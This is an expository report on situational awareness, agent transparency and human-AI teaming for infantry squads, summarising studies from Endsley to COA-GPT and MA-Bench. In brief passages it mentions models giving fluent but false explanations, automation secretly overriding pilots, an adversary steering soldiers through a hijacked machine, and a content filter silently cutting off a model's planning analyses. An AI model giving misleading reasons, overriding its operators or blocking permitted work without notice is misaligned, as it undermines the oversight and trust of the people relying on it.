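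On the patrol, the squad leader perceives a figure on a roof, closed shutters and an empty street. She comprehends the scene when she connects these details and concludes that the residents probably expect trouble, because the street should be full on market day. She projects when she works out that the road would bring her squad under that roof in about four minutes. A new private beside her may notice all the same things and conclude nothing. Endsley and Jones observe that novices can match experienced people at perception and still fall far short at comprehension.

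Comprehension matters so much because experienced people seldom compare options. In a 1993 study by Kaempf, Wolf and Miller, which Endsley and Jones cite, tactical commanders made 95 per cent of 183 decisions by recognising the type of situation they faced, and their response followed from that. If squad leaders work the same way, a planning assistant that ranks courses of action helps with a step they mostly skip. It would help more in unfamiliar situations, where they cannot rely on recognition.

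Situational awareness is limited mainly by attention, because people who attend more to one thing attend less to others. Endsley studied accident reports on commercial airliners and attributed 31 per cent of the accidents involving pilot error to poor awareness caused by attention problems. Experience reduces this limit, because a practised soldier knows what to expect and where to look.

### Awareness and Boyd's loop

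Endsley and Jones treat situational awareness as a more detailed description of observing and orienting. Perception roughly matches observing, while comprehension and projection belong to orientation. The OODA loop has no separate step for projection, although Richards counts predicting an action's effects as part of orientation.

The two models treat a person's background differently. Boyd counted culture, inheritance and past experience as parts of orientation. In Endsley's model, experience and expectations affect awareness, but awareness is only knowledge of the present situation. When the squad leader moves to the next village, she therefore keeps most of her orientation but has to build her awareness from scratch.

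### Whether awareness belongs to people or to systems

Endsley and Jones locate awareness in the individual, but others disagree. *Is situation awareness all in the mind* groups the positions by discipline. Psychologists place awareness in people's minds, and engineers place it in the objects people use. Specialists in systems ergonomics, who study people and equipment as one system, place it in the interaction between the two. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006) developed this last view into a theory in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*.

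The patrol shows the appeal of this view. The soldier flying the drone knows what is behind the village, the map records where the ditch runs, and the squad leader knows whom to ask. Nobody has the whole picture, yet the squad can still do its job. If the drone filmed a second man but the radio link dropped before the video reached her, it would be odd to say that she lost awareness of someone she never had a chance to see. *Broken components versus broken systems* makes this case in reply to the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who had questioned the concept of situational awareness itself. It agrees that a theory that treated the person as a broken component would deserve his criticism, and proposes keeping the concept but applying it to the system.

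In a 2015 review, Endsley replied that critics had misunderstood her model, and compared it with the distributed theory and other rivals. Her earlier work with Jones supports part of that reply because it already covers teams. Each member needs the awareness their job requires, and where two jobs overlap, both people need the same understanding.

For designers of soldiers' equipment, the distributed theory is better for finding where information was not passed on, while Endsley's is better for checking whether the person who has to give the order has understood that information. This understanding matters because a squad leader can act only on what she has grasped, even if her headset holds complete information about the village.

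### Measuring awareness

Another criticism is that the concept of situational awareness explains nothing. Investigators decide that a pilot lost awareness because he made a mistake, and then explain the mistake by the loss of awareness. Measuring awareness separately from performance avoids this circular reasoning.

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask participants about the scene, then compare the answers with the simulator's record. They could ask the squad leader how many people are on the roofs (perception), which of them can see into the ditch (comprehension) and where her drone will be in a minute (projection).

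The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) relies on self-rating. After the task, participants rate the demand on their attention (*D*), the attention they had available (*S*) and their understanding of the situation (*U*). The score is

*U* − (*D* − *S*).

On seven-point scales, a squad leader who rates her understanding at 6, the demand at 3 and her available attention at 5 scores 6 − (3 − 5) = 8.

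The two methods can disagree for at least two reasons. People can't lower their ratings for something they don't know they missed. If she has missed a second man lying behind the parapet, her answer to the SAGAT question about the roofs will be wrong, but her self-rating will stay at 8. SART also mixes knowledge with workload. A headset that makes the patrol feel easier might lower *D* from 3 to 1 and raise her score to 10, even if she has learned nothing new about the village. A supplier who reports that soldiers felt more aware may therefore have measured their comfort. Self-ratings are still worth collecting, because a high SART score with a low SAGAT score is a sign of overconfidence.

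SAGAT has weaknesses too. It requires pausing the task, which is possible in a simulation but not in a field exercise, and participants who expect questions about roofs will pay more attention to roofs. Some researchers instead ask questions during the task, disguised as radio messages from headquarters. A good score also doesn't guarantee good performance. One meta-analysis found that awareness measures predict performance well, but it included only statistically significant positive correlations, which made that finding almost inevitable.

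### More marks, less understanding

A display that adds information can improve perception but reduce comprehension. Suppose target cueing draws boxes around nine people in the village. The squad leader now sees all of them, including two she would have overlooked. But the boxes draw her attention to the people who are there, and the clue that mattered was the absence of the usual crowd, which the software doesn't mark. She could correctly report how many people are in view but misjudge what the residents expect to happen.

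Endsley and Jones warned that more data would not by itself produce more understanding. Their example is a command centre in the 1991 Gulf War that could handle more than 700,000 telephone calls and 152,000 messages a day. People could not sort and absorb that much, and the networks the armed forces were then planning would produce far more.

Showing fewer marks has a drawback too. A filter that removed everyone without a weapon would hide most of the evidence about how the villagers are behaving.

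### Supervising instead of doing

Awareness also suffers when a person stops doing a task and starts supervising a machine that does it. Researchers call such a person "out of the loop". People are bad at watching for rare faults, and someone who is given an answer misses what they would have learned about the problem by working it out. If the squad leader plans her route on a paper map, she notices a culvert and a wall along the way, so she already knows where else to go when the ditch turns out to be flooded. If she only picked the top route on the machine's list, she has to start planning again at a bad time.

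In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, an intermediate level of automation kept people only partly in the loop. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) summarises the result as an improvement in participants' perception but not their comprehension. A supervisor in that position can see what the system is doing without understanding what it means, and so may be slow to notice that it has gone wrong.

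The Army Research Laboratory found a similar problem with RoboLeader, a software agent that directs several robots for one person. Wright and colleagues report that RoboLeader reduced users' workload in earlier studies but did not always improve their awareness or performance. Performance sometimes fell at the highest level of autonomy.

One remedy is to leave part of the task with the person, though this loses some of the time the automation saved. Jessie Chen, a researcher at the laboratory, instead tried letting the machine do the work but having it show the user how it reached its recommendation.

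### Chen's transparency model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out what a software agent or robot should show its user. The model follows Endsley's levels, but the thing to be understood is now the machine:

- **Goal and action.** The planning assistant recommends the ditch, in order to reach the village unseen.
- **Reasoning.** The road is in view of the roof for 300 metres, and the squad leader has put cover ahead of speed.
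- **Forecast and uncertainty.** The ditch will take 14 minutes longer. The assistant does not know how deep the water is, because its latest image is two days old.

The purpose is calibrated trust, where the squad leader relies on the assistant when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Here the last item is the most useful to her because she may know that it rained overnight.

Endsley's levels build on one another, since people can't understand what they haven't noticed, but a designer can show Chen's levels in any combination. Chen suggested that under time pressure the recommended action and its forecast might be enough. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence research organisation, Bhaskara (2017) pointed out that nobody had yet tested this. A soldier on foot would probably need this combination most.

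### Experiments on transparency

The most favourable result comes from Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. College students sent unmanned vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, an agent offered two plans and recommended one, and the student chose between them. Intelligence messages gave the students some information of their own for judging the plans.

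According to Bhaskara, students who saw only the basic plan rejected about 55 per cent of the wrong recommendations, little better than chance. Students who also saw the agent's reasoning rejected 67 per cent, and those who saw both its reasoning and what it was uncertain about rejected 81 per cent. For correct recommendations, showing the reasoning raised acceptance from about 76 to 87 per cent, and showing the uncertainty added only 2 points. Showing uncertainty therefore helped mainly when the agent was wrong. Neither decision time nor workload changed measurably.

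This benefit sometimes comes with slower decisions. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a replication by Stowers and colleagues with a slightly different screen. Performance was again best with the fullest display and workload did not rise, but participants took significantly longer to decide. Of the tasks in these studies, the closest to the headset's is from a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues, in which people classified targets with the help of automatic software. Information about the sensors' accuracy and uncertainty improved their classifications, but it slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

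Mercado's and Stowers's figures show that people made better choices, but they don't measure situational awareness. The improvement may have come from better awareness or from something simpler, such as a warning that made people check. Only one of the five studies Bhaskara reviewed had tested awareness directly.

#### The robot squad member

That study used a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while monitoring the robot on a display. Each participant used four versions of the display. The first showed basic information, and each later version added one more element: the robot's reasoning, then its forecasts, then its uncertainty. The researchers paused the simulation to ask participants questions, as in SAGAT.

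Participants understood the robot's reasoning better and predicted its actions more accurately when the display showed forecasts as well as the reasoning. Perception did not differ among the versions, workload did not rise, and also showing uncertainty brought no further gain. The effect was modest. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* gives a figure equivalent to about 6 per cent of the variation in comprehension scores. According to Bhaskara, comprehension was not significantly better with forecasts than with the plainest version.

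The questions covered the robot's status, the reasons for its actions and what would happen to it next. A soldier could answer them all correctly without knowing any more about the street. She might know less, since she has to look away from it to read the display.

#### The convoy

Wright and colleagues also tested participants' awareness of their surroundings. Sixty adults, with an average age of 21, guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a town. They watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from "command" about their surroundings. RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes over three missions, six of them wrong. Participants could spot the wrong ones by comparing the map with messages from command.

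RoboLeader gave each group of 20 a different amount of information. The first group saw only its suggestion. The second also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog ahead. The third saw the suggestion, the reason, and how many hours old the information behind the reason was.

| Average result | Suggestion only | With the reason | With the reason and the report's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
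| Perception score | 1.35 | 0.10 | 3.85 |
| Comprehension score | 11.40 | 13.15 | 11.20 |
| Projection score | 1.90 | 3.85 | 6.15 |
| Trust in the agent, from 12 to 84 | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |

Participants who were given a short reason accepted about two thirds fewer mistakes. Adding the age of the report undid most of this gain, even though the information was true and seemed relevant. Wright and colleagues think participants found the age ambiguous, because a four-hour-old report of fog may no longer be accurate. Overall workload and decision time did not differ significantly among the groups.

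Differences in awareness do not explain this pattern. People who received the reason made far fewer mistakes than those who saw only the suggestion, but they were not significantly more aware at any level. People who also learned the report's age scored highest on perception and projection, yet they accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the group with the reason alone. Comprehension scores differed in the expected direction, but the differences were small enough to be chance. The group that caught the most mistakes also trusted the agent least, so designing the display to maximise users' trust would have meant choosing the wrong version.

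A second experiment gave participants information about the alternative route as well as the current one. This time, RoboLeader's explanations had little effect on how often they accepted its mistakes. Differences between participants mattered more, including how much they said they tended to rely on automation. The best explanation for an AI to give may therefore depend on what the soldier already knows and how readily she defers to a machine.

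#### From the desk to the patrol

Predictions can also hurt performance. In an earlier experiment by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviews, participants directed a simulated team of soldiers and a robot. They used more fuel when the display showed both predictions and reasons than when it showed only reasons. They also spent longer at each checkpoint when they had more information than the most basic display provided.

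Those extra seconds would be more dangerous for a squad leader than for someone at a desk. In the convoy experiments, the simulation paused after a participant acknowledged a suggestion and resumed only when they had accepted or rejected it, so nothing could go wrong while they read. On the patrol, the man on the roof keeps moving while the squad leader reads about the water in the ditch.

### Explanations from language models

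In Mercado's experiment, the agent's recommendations could be wrong, but its supporting information was always accurate. A language model, however, can give a fluent reason that is false or has little to do with how it reached its answer, and a convincing false reason could do more harm than no reason at all. If the planning assistant wrote that the road was visible from the roof, the squad leader would have to check that explanation as well as the recommendation.

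In Brazil, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an assistant for military image analysts that is meant to make such checking easier. It runs without an internet connection, searches the air force's manuals, answers in ordinary language and cites the passages it used. An analyst who doubts an answer can open the manual at the cited page, but this doesn't show whether the model interpreted the photograph correctly.

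Their pilot study compared the system with four Brazilian Air Force analysts, who had the manual available, on a ten-question test about electromagnetic waves and antennas. The system and the analysts both scored 8 out of 10, but the system took 7.1 minutes and the analysts took an average of 26.5. The analysts also wrote a target report by hand, and rated its mental demand at 6 out of 7 and the effort at 5.

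None of them used the assistant, because Dantas and colleagues have left that comparison for a later study. The pilot shows that the system can answer questions, but not how its answers affect an analyst's awareness. The assistant could improve awareness, since an analyst with 19 minutes to spare could study the image more closely. But analysts also learn to tell one radar from another by searching the manual, and those who stop searching may end up out of the loop, like the supervisors in Endsley and Kiris's experiment.

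Dantas and colleagues discuss evaluating such tools with standard questionnaires on workload, usability, trust and willingness to adopt the technology. An assistant could do well on all of these even if its users understood the images less well. A stricter trial would have the assistant give some wrong answers with plausible explanations, then switch it off and ask the analysts to identify what is in the image, explain its purpose and predict what the next image will show.

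## When an AI is a teammate and when it is a tool

Researchers define a human-AI team as people and AI systems whose work on a shared task depends on each other. Suppliers use the word "teammate" more broadly. They apply it even to a planning assistant that shows a squad leader exactly what it is doing but gives her no way to change it, and that may have no information about what she is trying to achieve.

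### What interdependence requires

In a 2004 article on making automation a "team player", Gary Klein and four colleagues describe what partners in joint work need from each other. Each must be able to predict roughly what the other will do and redirect the other when circumstances change. They also need enough shared understanding to interpret each other's messages and actions correctly, and they must keep repairing that understanding as they work.

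The squad leader's drone could in principle meet these requirements. She relies on it to see behind the village, and it relies on her judgment of what is worth seeing. She can predict that it will turn back when its battery runs low. Its software can predict that the squad will halt at the last wall before open ground, so it scouts beyond the wall first. She can redirect it with a brief command, and it can redirect her by warning that the ditch is flooded and asking whether to look for another way in. When she tells it to watch the well, it also follows the people who come for water.

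Her target cueing meets almost none of them. She depends on the markers, but the dependence isn't mutual, and the software would draw the same boxes for any wearer. That makes it a tool. Its consistent behavior also makes it easier to learn and test.

Some automation is neither a good tool nor a good teammate because its users can't predict or direct it. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* describes Beers's study of an air disaster in which faulty sensor data set off automatic nose-down commands. The pilots faced contradictory warnings, and nobody had trained them to understand or override the system. Beers concludes that aircraft should never secretly override human control.

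### Levels of automation

An older way to describe how people work with machines is to rank how much the machine does. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels in a study of remote-controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the option before carrying it out. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

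Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale in 2000 by applying it separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The squad leader's equipment might gather information with little supervision, suggest a route at level 4 and leave all the shooting to people. Separate levels are much more useful to a designer than a single number, and the four functions are similar enough to the stages of Boyd's loop that a team can use both.

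A level still describes only who does what. Suppose two planning assistants both work at level 5, but one accepts the reply "not the ditch, it rained last night" and produces a new plan, while the other accepts only yes or no. The squad leader can direct the first far better. The scale also encourages people to think that giving a machine more autonomy must leave the person with less control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman disputes this with the example of a digital camera, which sets focus and exposure automatically while the photographer keeps control of the picture.

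A division of tasks can also go out of date within minutes. Lane and Rexwinkle (2023), in *Human Autonomy Teaming & the Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory*, a set of Army Research Laboratory slides, sum up the usual approach to dividing tasks as "Who gets what job?" They think it suits simple settings, where the rules and the machine's abilities stay the same. In war, the enemy can change how well the machine works. If smoke blinds the thermal sensor, soldiers have to immediately take back the job of spotting people, without waiting for an engineer. In the worst case Lane and Rexwinkle consider, the enemy leaves the machine running and uses it to steer soldiers towards decisions that suit the enemy.

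The Army's cyber units have started giving AI agents specialised "work roles" under human supervisors, and commanders decide which operational risks the agents may handle, according to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions*. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank said in October 2026 that Army Cyber Command was constantly refining human oversight of AI, as reported by Ceder (2026) in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*.

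### Partnership that changes with the moment

Lane and Rexwinkle propose treating soldiers and machines as partners whose relationship evolves over time. They draw on a 2021 paper by Jason Metcalfe and colleagues at the laboratory, *Systemic Oversimplification Limits the Potential for Human-AI Partnership*. Metcalfe's group argued that a person's or machine's capability at a real task depends on how certain the information is, how much time there is to respond and how complex the task is, and that the best way to combine people and machines changes with these conditions. The group pictured the possible combinations as a landscape, whereas Sheridan and Verplank had arranged them as a ladder.

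Three moments of the patrol fall in different parts of that landscape.

| Moment | Certainty of information | Time available | Complexity | A sensible partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small attack drone dives at the squad | High | About ten seconds | Low | The software sounds the alarm without asking, and the soldiers carry out a drill |
| A figure appears on the roof | Low | Seconds to a minute | Moderate | The software keeps watching him and reports changes, while the squad leader judges who he is |
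| The squad halts to choose between road and ditch | Mixed | Several minutes | High | The squad leader and the planning assistant take turns revising the plans |

The same AI assistant may have to change roles instantly. If somebody opens fire while the squad leader is comparing routes, she has seconds to decide instead of minutes. An assistant fixed at level 5 would still wait for her approval. A better one would stop comparing routes and point to the nearest cover.

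However, a partner that keeps changing roles is harder to predict. If the assistant has switched to emergency mode and the squad leader hasn't noticed, she may think its arrow is a carefully considered recommendation. A designer who adopts the landscape therefore has to make each switch obvious, which isn't necessary with a fixed level.

None of the three dimensions measures how much harm a mistake could do. Deciding whether a figure is carrying a bag and deciding whether he is a lawful target could be about equally difficult, with the same poor image and the same five seconds, but only the second decision could get an innocent man killed. The Army researcher Vernon Lawhern made consequence the main consideration when he spoke to AFCEA, an association for military communications. He said a robot vacuum cleaner can manage alone because bumping into furniture does little harm, but where the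 result might be catastrophic, a person in the loop provides a way to control the AI. Consequence works best as a fourth dimension. Metcalfe's group offered a theoretical construct without thresholds at which software should change roles, so engineers would still have to find those by experiment.

### Working with an unfamiliar partner

Squads lose people and gain replacements, so a machine teammate will often have to work with somebody new. A user model that takes weeks to build is no help on that person's first day.

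A simple game shows why this is hard. A soldier and a ground robot reach a building and have to cover different sides of it. The robot can go left and the soldier right, or the reverse, and both conventions work equally well. The pair scores 1 if they follow the same convention and 0 otherwise.

Engineers often train an AI agent through self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. By accident it settles on going left. Its copies have settled on the same thing, so it scores 1 every time and appears to have mastered the game. Then it meets a partner who uses each convention half the time, and its expected score is

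½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

More self-play would never reveal the problem, because the copies always agree. Having the robot choose at random wouldn't help either. If it goes left with probability *a*, it scores *a*/2 + (1 − *a*)/2, which is always 0.5.

The robot has to learn something about its partner. Suppose half of all soldiers always use one convention and the rest always use the other. A robot that guesses in the first round and copies the soldier afterwards scores 0.5 on average in that round and 1 in every later one. Over ten rounds its average is (0.5 + 9)/10 = 0.95. The self-play robot still averages 0.5, since it scores 1 in every round with half the soldiers and 0 with the rest. If a soldier chose at random in each round, the robot couldn't predict his next move from his past ones, and the two would have to agree on a side beforehand.

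#### Training for varied partners

In 2010, Peter Stone and colleagues challenged researchers to build an agent that can join a team without coordinating in advance, a problem known as ad hoc teamwork. One common solution gives the agent a library of partner types and lets it work out which type it has met. For example, suppose a robot knows two equally likely types of soldier, one that goes left nine times in ten and one that goes right nine times in ten. Seeing a soldier go left once raises the robot's confidence that the soldier is the "left" type from 50 to 90 per cent. The method works less well with a soldier who fits none of the types in the library.

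Other-play, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, prevents an agent from learning arbitrary conventions. During training, the algorithm randomly swaps the labels of interchangeable options, such as left and right, so the agent can't rely on its partner having the same accidental preference. If the game also had a third option worth 0.9, such as both stopping until the soldier points, the agent would learn to choose it. Designers have to specify which options are interchangeable, which is easy in a game but much harder in a real village.

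Hu's group tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Twenty people from a board-game club scored an average of about 16 points out of 25 with the other-play agent and about 9 with a self-play agent. The following year, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, had 29 people play Hanabi with an other-play agent and with a program that followed hand-written rules. Scores with the two partners did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based one and generally viewed the learned one negatively. A soldier who dislikes a machine in this way may stop using it, even if it performs just as well.

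In fictitious co-play, an AI agent trains with partners of varying skill. DJ Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained a set of agents by self-play and saved copies of each at early, middle and late stages. The early copies played poorly, so they stood in for beginners. A new agent then learned to work with all the copies. When 114 people played Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen together, they scored higher with this agent than with those trained by other methods, and they preferred it.

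In 2025 Kunal Jha and colleagues varied the task instead of the partner, training an agent with a single partner in a huge range of automatically generated kitchens. The agent cooperated with people better than the alternatives they tested. No routine suited every kitchen, so it had to learn general habits, such as keeping out of the way. This result links generalisation to new partners with generalisation to new situations, which researchers had mostly studied separately.

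These experiments support training with variety, but they are weaker evidence about soldiers. The games have fixed rules and a score that both players can see, and no enemy tries to break up the partnership. Armies also have their own way to solve the two-convention game: they teach everyone the same convention. A replacement knows the squad's hand signals on the first day because the whole army uses them, and engineers could program a robot to follow them too. Varied training is more useful for habits that no manual covers, such as how far ahead of the squad a drone should fly when people are nervous.

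### Telling a machine what one wants

A commander's order leaves much unstated, and subordinates have to infer the rest from its purpose. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a design for planning software, gives the example of an order to seize an objective, which also implies securing the road to it. The design requires more precision in this early analysis than in any other stage of planning, because mistakes in it tend to produce flawed courses of action.

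#### COA-GPT

The Army Research Laboratory's main experiment in conveying intent is COA-GPT (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), a planning assistant built around a language model. The model first receives instructions and short extracts from military doctrine, such as a list of the forms of attack. A commander adds the objective, the terrain and the positions of both sides, in text or with a map image. Within seconds the model returns a course of action with a name, a summary of the strategy and one command for every friendly unit. The commander sees it as arrows on a map, asks for changes in ordinary language and gets a revised version.

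Goecks and Waytowich tested the system in the computer game StarCraft II, modified to represent an Army battle. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective on the far side. A plan earned 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat across a bridge. For each version of the system, they generated five plans and simulated each plan ten times.

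Without human feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than earlier AI methods, including one that needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. Feedback improved the scores and made them more consistent. The best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average score. This was a strong result because COA-GPT had no training in the game and gave each unit a single order at the start, while the expert could steer the units throughout the battle.

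It also lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suspect this was because it could not adjust its orders once the fighting began. The scoring partly hides these losses because a unit gains 10 points for crossing a bridge and loses 10 if it is then destroyed, though a real commander would not consider the two equal.

The experiment showed that the model could follow orders, but it did not test whether the model could infer what a commander wanted from a vaguer remark such as "I can't afford to lose the scouts". The researchers wrote two feedback messages in advance and used them for every plan. One told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aircraft. The other told a named scout to hold one bridge and the rest of the force to attack the artillery in two groups. The enemy also followed a simple script, defending fixed positions while one aircraft flew a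 set patrol, and the model knew exactly where every enemy unit was.

The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations old, and the laboratory has since changed the way people communicate with the system. At Project Convergence, a large Army experiment held at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026, leaders at several levels of command could direct its AI agents by drawing on a shared map. In the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, explained the change by calling clear communication of intent across a scattered team of soldiers and machines a major scientific hurdle. Drawing helps because a line along the ditch is quicker to make and less ambiguous than a written description. But the line shows where to go and not why, so the model could still send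 the squad along a flooded ditch because she had drawn it.

The Army's account appeared halfway through the exercise and gives no results. It repeats the 2024 paper's promise that planning will shrink from days or hours to seconds. The laboratory still plans to study how generative AI changes the work of planning staffs and which skills planners will need, which are questions about a team that can't be answered with a game score.

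#### What current models leave out

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on mission analysis, the step in which a military staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a plan. COA-GPT's test skipped this step. The benchmark gave 20 models the documents a staff would receive at the start of a crisis and asked for a mission analysis. Each of the ten invented scenarios came with ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory. Experts wrote 1,257 requirements for a good analysis, and another model marked the answers against them.

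The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, answers included 58 per cent of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33 per cent of those the models had to infer. In one scenario, for instance, US forces protect Cuban civilians while preparing plans for regime change that have not yet been authorised. A good staff would warn the commander to keep the two visibly apart, and to meet one requirement, the model must give this warning. The models scored lowest, at 31 per cent, on identifying the information a commander would need before making a decision, and they also did poorly at foreseeing when decisions would arise.

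At least 60 per cent of the failures were omissions. A squad leader can correct a wrong sentence in a plan more easily than she can notice a missing warning, and fluent language makes the gap harder to see. Claude Fable 5.1 had a different problem, a content filter that cut off every analysis of one scenario and four out of five of another. A staff that relied on it would have lost its planning support in the middle of a crisis, with no message to explain why.

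Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not test a human staff, so nobody knows how well one would do. The experts who checked the marking agreed with each other only moderately, so even a very good staff might score well below 100 per cent. The models also had a limit of 3,000 words and moderate reasoning effort, and they worked alone. People and models working together might cover each other's gaps. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a wargame at the Army's staff college in November 2025 in which AI increased output and led novice planners to apply doctrine in more depth. The account came from within military education, where enthusiasm for the method is strong, but it covers people and AI working together, which is how an army would use the technology.

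### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Defenders of the word "teammate" think it directs attention to the combination of human and machine. The Atlantic Council (2023), an American think tank, argues that armed forces must adopt human-machine teaming or risk losing their advantage over rivals. Its definition covers both robots and AI agents with no physical form. A 2024 joint study by RUSI, a British defence institute, and an American partner treats human-machine "collaboration" and "teaming" as separate ideas. A 2022 report by the US National Academies is more cautious. It reviews decades of research on human teams for lessons about AI, but concentrates on systems that support human control. On this view, a machine can belong to a team without being equal to its human members, as a search dog does.

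A practical benefit of treating an AI as a teammate is that designers will measure how well the whole team performs. James Ryseff, a policy analyst at the research institute RAND, makes this case in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (2024), using the example of software that looks for roadside bombs. Soldiers might find 80 per cent of the bombs on their own. One program finds 60 per cent, but all of them are badly hidden ones that the soldiers would have found anyway, so the team still finds 80 per cent. A second program finds only 10 per cent, but the soldiers would have missed all of those, so the team finds 90 per cent. The first program looks six times better when tested alone, so designers have to test the whole team to see that the second is the one worth having.

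#### Misplaced trust

Critics fear that soldiers will trust a "teammate" for the wrong reasons. Shneiderman thinks the metaphor leads designers to imitate people instead of building powerful tools under clear human control, and that it makes it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Ryseff, who uses the language of teams freely, says trust can be misplaced because people assume that others are telling the truth unless they notice signs of deception, and a machine never shows those signs. He also warns that badly designed teams can perform worse than the AI would alone, which would tempt commanders to remove the human.

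For the same reason, Ryseff distrusts explanations. He writes that in experiments, explanations have repeatedly made people defer to AI without making the team more accurate. But in the convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, people accepted far fewer wrong suggestions when they saw a short reason. This may be because they could compare the reason with messages from command, so it showed them where to look. Ryseff considers people who already know the right answer and people who have no way to find it, and an explanation doesn't help either group much. A squad leader is often in between. She may not know whether the ditch is dry, but if the assistant says it is, she can send someone to look.

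Ryseff would rather have soldiers practise with prototype machines under realistic conditions until they know by instinct where the machines fail. This is a sensible way to build calibrated trust, but each soldier would learn only about failures that occurred during training, and an update could make that knowledge outdated.

RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (Wong, Hou and colleagues, July 2025) examines the difficulties the Army might face in pairing soldiers with AI for specific combat tasks. It sets a demanding standard for military teamwork. It observes that in the best small units, one soldier can instantly recognise another in the dark by his silhouette and walk, and that the best staffs gradually absorb their commander's style and needs. The report expects the Army to borrow from civilian experience, but to adapt it substantially to military life.

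Both of RAND's examples involve knowledge of individuals that people gain by living and working together. COA-GPT's published tests include nothing similar, since every user would get the same assistant. A soldier might learn a program's habits, but today's programs wouldn't detect that she had. By the standard of a good squad, today's planning assistants are therefore tools that take direction well. The Army prefers a more modest term, "human-machine integration". *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) uses it for infantry experiments with ground robots, where it describes robots joining a unit without suggesting that they have a bond with anyone in it.

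#### Teaming as a reason for more automation

A more political criticism is that talk of teaming helps to justify automation that the armed forces want anyway. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied US defence research calls from 2007 to 2023, using a collection of 7,187 documents. They describe a recurring "one small problem" caveat, in which an agency praises the progress of a military technology, admits that a problem remains, and treats the problem as grounds for more funding, never as a reason to doubt the project. One call for basic research, for example, promoted brain-machine interfaces as a way to integrate soldiers with future AI agents.

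Lane and Rexwinkle's slides follow this pattern. They first warn that technology and war are moving faster than soldiers can decide and act, then propose more technology as the remedy, with machines that adapt to soldiers and share the decisions. They also give a reason the Army needs teaming to work. An Abrams tank has four soldiers for one machine. In the future platoons they describe, the number of soldiers per system falls below one and keeps falling. If 12 soldiers ran 15 vehicles, drones and software agents, many would look after more than one, and nobody could give a single machine the attention a tank crew gives its tank.

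An earlier project at the laboratory went further. According to MilitarySpot, Marathe, who now runs the COA-GPT programme, described a method of combining human and machine judgements that treats the human "as a special class of sensor" and not as the final authority. It gives more weight to whichever source is better suited to the task, so it would sometimes favour the soldier. But it reduces interdependence to whose data is more reliable, and a squad leader's job is to give orders as well as information. In 2026, however, Marathe said that the Army was arming soldiers with AI, not replacing them.

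Widder and colleagues chose documents for close reading and call their analysis indicative, so it can't establish how common the pattern is. Honest research funders in any field also admit problems and pay people to solve them. Smaller vehicle crews can mean fewer soldiers killed if a robot meets the enemy first. The criticism is strongest where a programme has already cut the crew on the assumption that the machines will become good partners. If the machines turn out to be only tools, fewer soldiers will have more equipment to operate.

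## How an AI can adapt to one person

An AI learns about a soldier from sensors and records. Engineers usually organise the work as a cycle in which the system collects data about her, estimates her condition or preferences, adjusts its behaviour, and checks whether the change helped.

An AI can estimate a soldier's passing state, such as exhaustion, her skills, or the values and style behind her decisions. A state may last minutes, while a skill takes weeks to build and values can last for years, so the software has to discard old data at different speeds. It can also mistake one for another. If a squad leader doesn't answer a radio message, a microphone picks up the same silence whether she is overloaded, hasn't learned the new call signs, or thinks the message can wait. She needs to hear the message again in the first case, an explanation in the second, and to be left alone in the third.

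### A complete cycle for infantry

In the early 2000s, Honeywell built a closed-loop adaptive system for foot soldiers with funding from the Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Closing the Loop of an Adaptive System with Cognitive State* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2004) describes a raid whose commander did not hear that the plan had changed until another officer grabbed him. The system's Communications Scheduler chose when and how to deliver messages to a platoon leader based on how much attention he seemed to have free.

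It sensed him through electrodes on the scalp, which record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), and through measurements of his heart, skin, muscles and pupils. Software condensed these signals into five gauges. One of them, the engagement index, compares the power of brain waves in three frequency bands:

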